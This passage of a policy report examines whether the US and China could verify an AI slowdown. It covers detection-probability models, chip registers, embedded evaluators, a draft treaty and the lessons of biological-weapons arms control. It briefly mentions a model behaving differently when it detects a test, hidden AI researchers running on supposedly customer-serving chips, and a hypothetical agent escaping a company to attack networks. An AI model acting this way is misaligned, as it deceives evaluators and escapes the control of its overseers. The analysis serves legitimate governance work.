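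But such a ban would slow the United States more than China and reduce its lead. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, largely because of American pressure, so a general halt to exports would do little to Huawei. It would hurt the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American companies. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Europe relies on the United States for AI chips, cloud computing and defence.

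ASML is more useful to Europe for bargaining over access to American models. An American government considering cutting Europe off would have to weigh its own reliance on ASML's machines to make its chips. Europe 2031 suggests using this leverage to get more American chips for European data centres.

Europe could also try to mediate between Washington and Beijing. Neither has much reason to fear that Europe will reach AGI first, and European cities have long hosted international organisations and arms control talks. But Europe is an American ally and helps keep advanced chip-making equipment out of China, so Beijing may not regard it as neutral. Europe can't count on American cooperation either. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a joint declaration with France and dozens of other countries, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

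Britain's influence comes instead from its AI Security Institute, which has the staff and experience to test the most advanced models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. The institute could help check whether companies were complying with a future agreement, but it works so closely with its American counterpart that China might want its own inspectors.

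## Could rivals agree to slow down and check each other?

The United States could probably slow down for a few months on its own. A slowdown lasting years would require China to slow down as well, and each government would want to check that the other was keeping its word.

In the RAND example with c = 5, a country gets 77 by racing while its rival holds back, 70 if both hold back, and 65 if both race. A promise that nobody checks is therefore worth breaking. Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d. The other country starts racing before the cheat has gained anything, and both get 65. The expected value of cheating is then

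77(1 − d) + 65d = 77 − 12d

This is less than 70 if d is above 7/12, or about 58 percent, so the agreement would still hold even if inspectors missed two out of every five cheats.

In general, d has to be above 1 − c/12, where 12 is what a country gains by racing alone and c is the danger that racing adds. Penalties lower this threshold. In the last column, a country caught cheating loses another 8, for example because other countries stop selling it chips.

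| Danger that racing adds (c) | Detection needed | Detection needed with a penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 35% |
| 10 | 17% | 10% |
| 12 or more | None | None |

In the last row the game is a stag hunt, so neither side would benefit from cheating, even if nobody noticed. Inspections would still be useful, because each side needs some confidence in the other. The table also suggests that the governments least worried about AI would need the strictest inspections and be the least willing to accept them.

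### What "in time" means

Inspectors need to find a cheat's secret project before it succeeds. The table shows how likely they are to do so if their chance of finding it is the same every month.

| Time available | 10% chance per month | 20% chance per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 49% |
| 6 months | 47% | 74% |
| 12 months | 72% | 93% |

If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of detecting a secret project, they need about nine months to pass the 58 percent mark. The other government also needs time to study the evidence and restart its own programme. If a secret project would take ten months to gain an unbeatable lead and the response would take three, inspectors have only seven months to detect it. Their chance of doing so, d, is then 52 percent, which is too low for the agreement to hold.

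Faster progress makes secret projects harder to catch. If AI doubled the speed of research, a project that used to need a year would need six months. Inspectors with a 10 percent chance of finding the project each month would have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year. To have the same chance within six months, they would need to raise their monthly chance to 19 percent.

Inspectors can't simply raise the alarm more readily, because false alarms would add up. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, they would have a 46 percent chance of at least one within a year. An agreement that collapsed at every alarm would not last long, so the two sides would need a way to investigate suspicions, and investigating would use up some of the same months.

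### What could inspectors check?

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, and few factories can make them. Inspectors could therefore start by counting chips, matching factory records against deliveries to data centres. Finding the chips already in use would be harder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose combining company reports, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. They point out that the danger depends on the number of uncounted chips, not their share of the total. A register that missed 1 percent of ten million chips would omit 100,000, more than the estimated capacity of the Horinger data centre.

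Outside researchers can already roughly estimate a company's chip sales or a large site's capacity. But no international register exists, and Nvidia's software for locating its chips is optional. Counting the chips that Huawei sells inside China would require Beijing's help.

Satellites can already monitor data centres from above, but they can't show how the owners use the chips inside. Inspectors could learn a lot about that from the traffic between chips. Pretraining a large model keeps thousands of chips in constant contact, while a small group can answer a customer's question. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because much of it consists of a model writing answers to practice problems, which looks a lot like serving customers. Reliable remote checks on what chips are doing were still at an early stage in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, who would begin by giving inspectors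 continuous physical access.

On-site inspectors could compare the chips with the register, read the operating records and repeat part of a training run to check the records. They could also demand to visit suspicious buildings. They would miss any site that nobody suspected, and they might learn commercial or military secrets. International inspectors already do similar work at nuclear and chemical plants, but nobody has the right to inspect both American and Chinese AI data centres.

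Embedded evaluators, the basis of Amodei's first step, work inside a company and can see its plans, test results and unreleased models. They would be the best way to check compliance with a waiting period, because a chip count can't show whether an engineer is using last month's model or last year's. But evaluators would miss secret government projects and companies that didn't take part, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

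This method is the closest to ready for use within one country, but perhaps the furthest from ready for use between rivals. Anthropic has promised evaluators the same access as its employees, and British and American institutes already test models. Yet in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). It is hard to imagine the same government letting Chinese officials work inside the company.

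A mild slowdown may therefore be harder to verify than a drastic one. Inspectors could notice a forbidden data centre much more easily than a company that used its newest model two weeks too early.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful countries could join.

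The main limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴: banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴: allowed with approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²²: allowed without approval.

The ban would start at a tenth of the number of training calculations at which the EU's rules for the strongest models apply. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025.

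The next table shows why the draft combines a limit on training with a limit on chips. It assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. The last column covers a run a thousand times larger than the ban allows, which is closer in size to the leading companies' runs.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
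| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 79 years |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 9 hours | 1 year |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 28 minutes | 20 days |

A small hidden cluster could not train a leading model with today's methods. The greater danger is that a government could expel the inspectors and switch its existing data centres to training. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping these data centres makes such a breakout faster. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they already use.

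The limits would also weaken as methods improved. If models became three times as efficient every year, after five years a cheater would need only 1/243 as many calculations to get the same result. The thousand-chip cluster could then do in four months what would now take it 79 years. A single invention can raise efficiency suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

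For this reason the draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

That is the weakest part of the plan, and it has weakened further since they wrote it. They say that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. According to Amodei, AI had already begun to speed up its own development by the summer of 2026. Inspectors can interview human scientists, but they could miss thousands of copies of an AI researcher running on chips that a company says are serving customers.

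Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions and bans on selling chips to countries outside the treaty. If those failed, members could disrupt a forbidden project, which would bring back the dangers of deterrence by sabotage. Scher and colleagues think other countries would have to take part because, if only the United States and China agreed, someone else would catch up within a couple of years.

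They acknowledge that the treaty would end the United States' lead, prevent useful advances and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept it, so they suggest working towards it in stages, starting with openness about AI projects and measures to build trust.

### Why would the country behind agree?

A country that is behind has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it behind. In the earlier example of unequal rivals, where second place is worth 40, China can expect 52 by holding back and 56 by racing alone.

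The leader could change this by sharing what it discovers. If American drugs, materials and AI services raised the value of second place above 45, China would do better by holding back, provided it would lose those benefits by racing. If it could race and still receive them, second place would have to be worth more than 50. The United States would have plenty of room to make this offer, since it can expect 88 if both countries hold back and 68 if both race.

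Sharing model weights or training methods would defeat the purpose because it would help China train models, while sharing a new cancer drug would not. China would also have to believe the offer, and it might suspect that the United States would cut it off later, after China had fallen too far behind to compete.

Current American policy works against cooperation with China on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries so they could fix weaknesses in their software, but included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. They say that giving China access to such models has become politically impossible in Washington. China has also been wary of American offers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it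 was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

A deal should be easier to reach when neither country is clearly ahead, because neither has to accept second place. The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have preserved the American advantage. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

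But in the moratorium model, equal rivals also depend more on trust, so they would need inspections more. It is also unclear whether the United States and China are near parity. Their models are months apart, but the United States has many times more computing power. A limit on the size of training runs would take away much of that advantage, which should appeal to Beijing and worry Washington. If the Americans expect their computing power to matter more next year while the Chinese expect to have better chips, both may prefer to wait.

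### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade disputes. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his commitment conditional on the other's, and they set up no inspections.

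Alarm about Claude Mythos revived the talks. After Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI. The two sides held the first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In those talks, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but did not open its controls on chip exports to negotiation (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

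Xi and Trump approved the channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. They also agreed to continue the dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthrough from the visit, though the two countries also planned a memorandum on military crisis communications. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

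A warning channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks. Without an explanation, Beijing might think the US government was behind the attack. But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

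Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, whatever AI recommended. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. At the Asia-Pacific summit held in the city at the same time, Trump said he opposed global rules that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

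Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account reported any results from the November round of the AI dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions again, including on computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, but they have not agreed to slow down or to let anyone inspect a data centre.

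MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which technical experts exchange testing methods and each country adopts whatever it finds useful. They oppose treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. Their model is the nuclear statement, in which each leader endorsed human control because he already thought it sensible. That approach works when neither side is tempted to do otherwise, as in a stag hunt where both expect restraint, but it wouldn't restrain a government that wanted to race while its rival held back.

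### How China sees American calls to slow down

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also asked for tighter chip controls and said democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global governance (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

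Chinese commentators went further. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that countries should not use AI governance to lock in an existing advantage or hold others back. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Qi that American companies were calling for a slowdown because their lead was getting harder to keep, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

Both interviews appeared in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what its officials think in private. But the accusation of containment has some basis, because Amodei's plan would keep China in second place.

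Evaluators could test Ma's prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they delayed some of their work, but Beijing has no way to check. If evaluators whom China trusted could confirm the delays, American restraint would look less like a trick. The draft treaty would do more to counter the charge of containment, because the United States would give up more than China. For the same reason, it would be much harder to win support for it in Washington.

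China has its own proposals for governing AI. Xi called in July for shared rules and technical standards, and Chinese diplomats stress that poorer countries should have access to the technology. These are promising subjects for talks, but none of them is an offer to slow China's AI development.

### What role could Russia play?

A limit on training would not need Russia's consent, at least at first. The servers that reached Russia from India in 2024 would need about nine years to do 10²⁷ calculations. It could still undermine an agreement by hiding chips for another country or buying them from smugglers. Russia also has a veto in the UN Security Council, so a treaty that relied on the Council for enforcement would need its cooperation.

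Russian officials have sent mixed signals. Putin said in October that the world needed to work out rules for using AI in good time (RT's Russian service, 2026). A few weeks earlier, his envoy Kirill Dmitriev had dismissed American calls for a slower pace, writing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle (Vesti.ru, 2026). Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov saw even the name "super intelligence" as part of an American plan for technological dominance, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

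Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) does not list AI among the main subjects of their declaration. The nuclear talks could still give Russia a useful role, because all three countries have an interest in keeping AI away from launch decisions and Russia has far more influence over nuclear weapons than over the training of AI models.

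### Biological weapons, a ban without inspectors

Governments have tried before to ban a dangerous technology without inspections. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and asked for nothing in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

The United States gave up less by this decision than it might seem. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and many of Nixon's advisers saw little military use for germs, which act slowly and depend on the weather. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the RAND model's terms, the United States had little to gain by racing and some reason to fear that others would learn from its research.

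The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the power to veto an investigation. The Soviet government had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments did not think the weapons important enough to insist on them.

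The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to make civilian medicines. At its peak the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

The secret almost came out in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce the weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He later led the team that disproved it and published the evidence in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Western governments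 had learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

Detection therefore took about 15 years and depended on an accident and a defector. AI develops so quickly that detection that slow would be no better than none. The United States could survive being cheated for so long because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, but a country cheated in a race to superintelligence might have no such protection.

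Without inspections, Soviet scientists also misjudged what the Americans were doing. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon's decision was a trick and that the United States had a secret programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found that they had long been out of use. Earlier visits might not have stopped the Soviet military, but they would have made its programme harder to justify. The same could be true of AI. When Ma says no American company will really slow down, he makes much the same assumption as Alibek did.

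Later attempts to add inspections failed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. American AI companies could object to inspections for the same reasons.

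The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, limiting each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Inspectors visited bases, checked how many warheads selected missiles carried, and watched the gates of missile factories. Satellites monitored much of the rest. By December 2001 the United States and Russia had both made the required cuts.

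Missiles were easier to inspect than germs because they were large, expensive and hard to use for anything else. AI falls between the two. A data centre the size of Horinger is as hard to hide as a missile base, but its owner can switch it from harmless work to forbidden training within hours. AI research is more like work on germs, since a small group can do it in an ordinary building for reasons that sound innocent. Model weights may be even harder to monitor, because anyone who has them can copy them.

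*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that START also took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Nine years before the Shenzhen meeting, the transformer was only a few months old. Negotiators would have to agree on an AI treaty much faster, and might save time by first exchanging chip counts and visits to the largest data centres, which are the easiest things to check.
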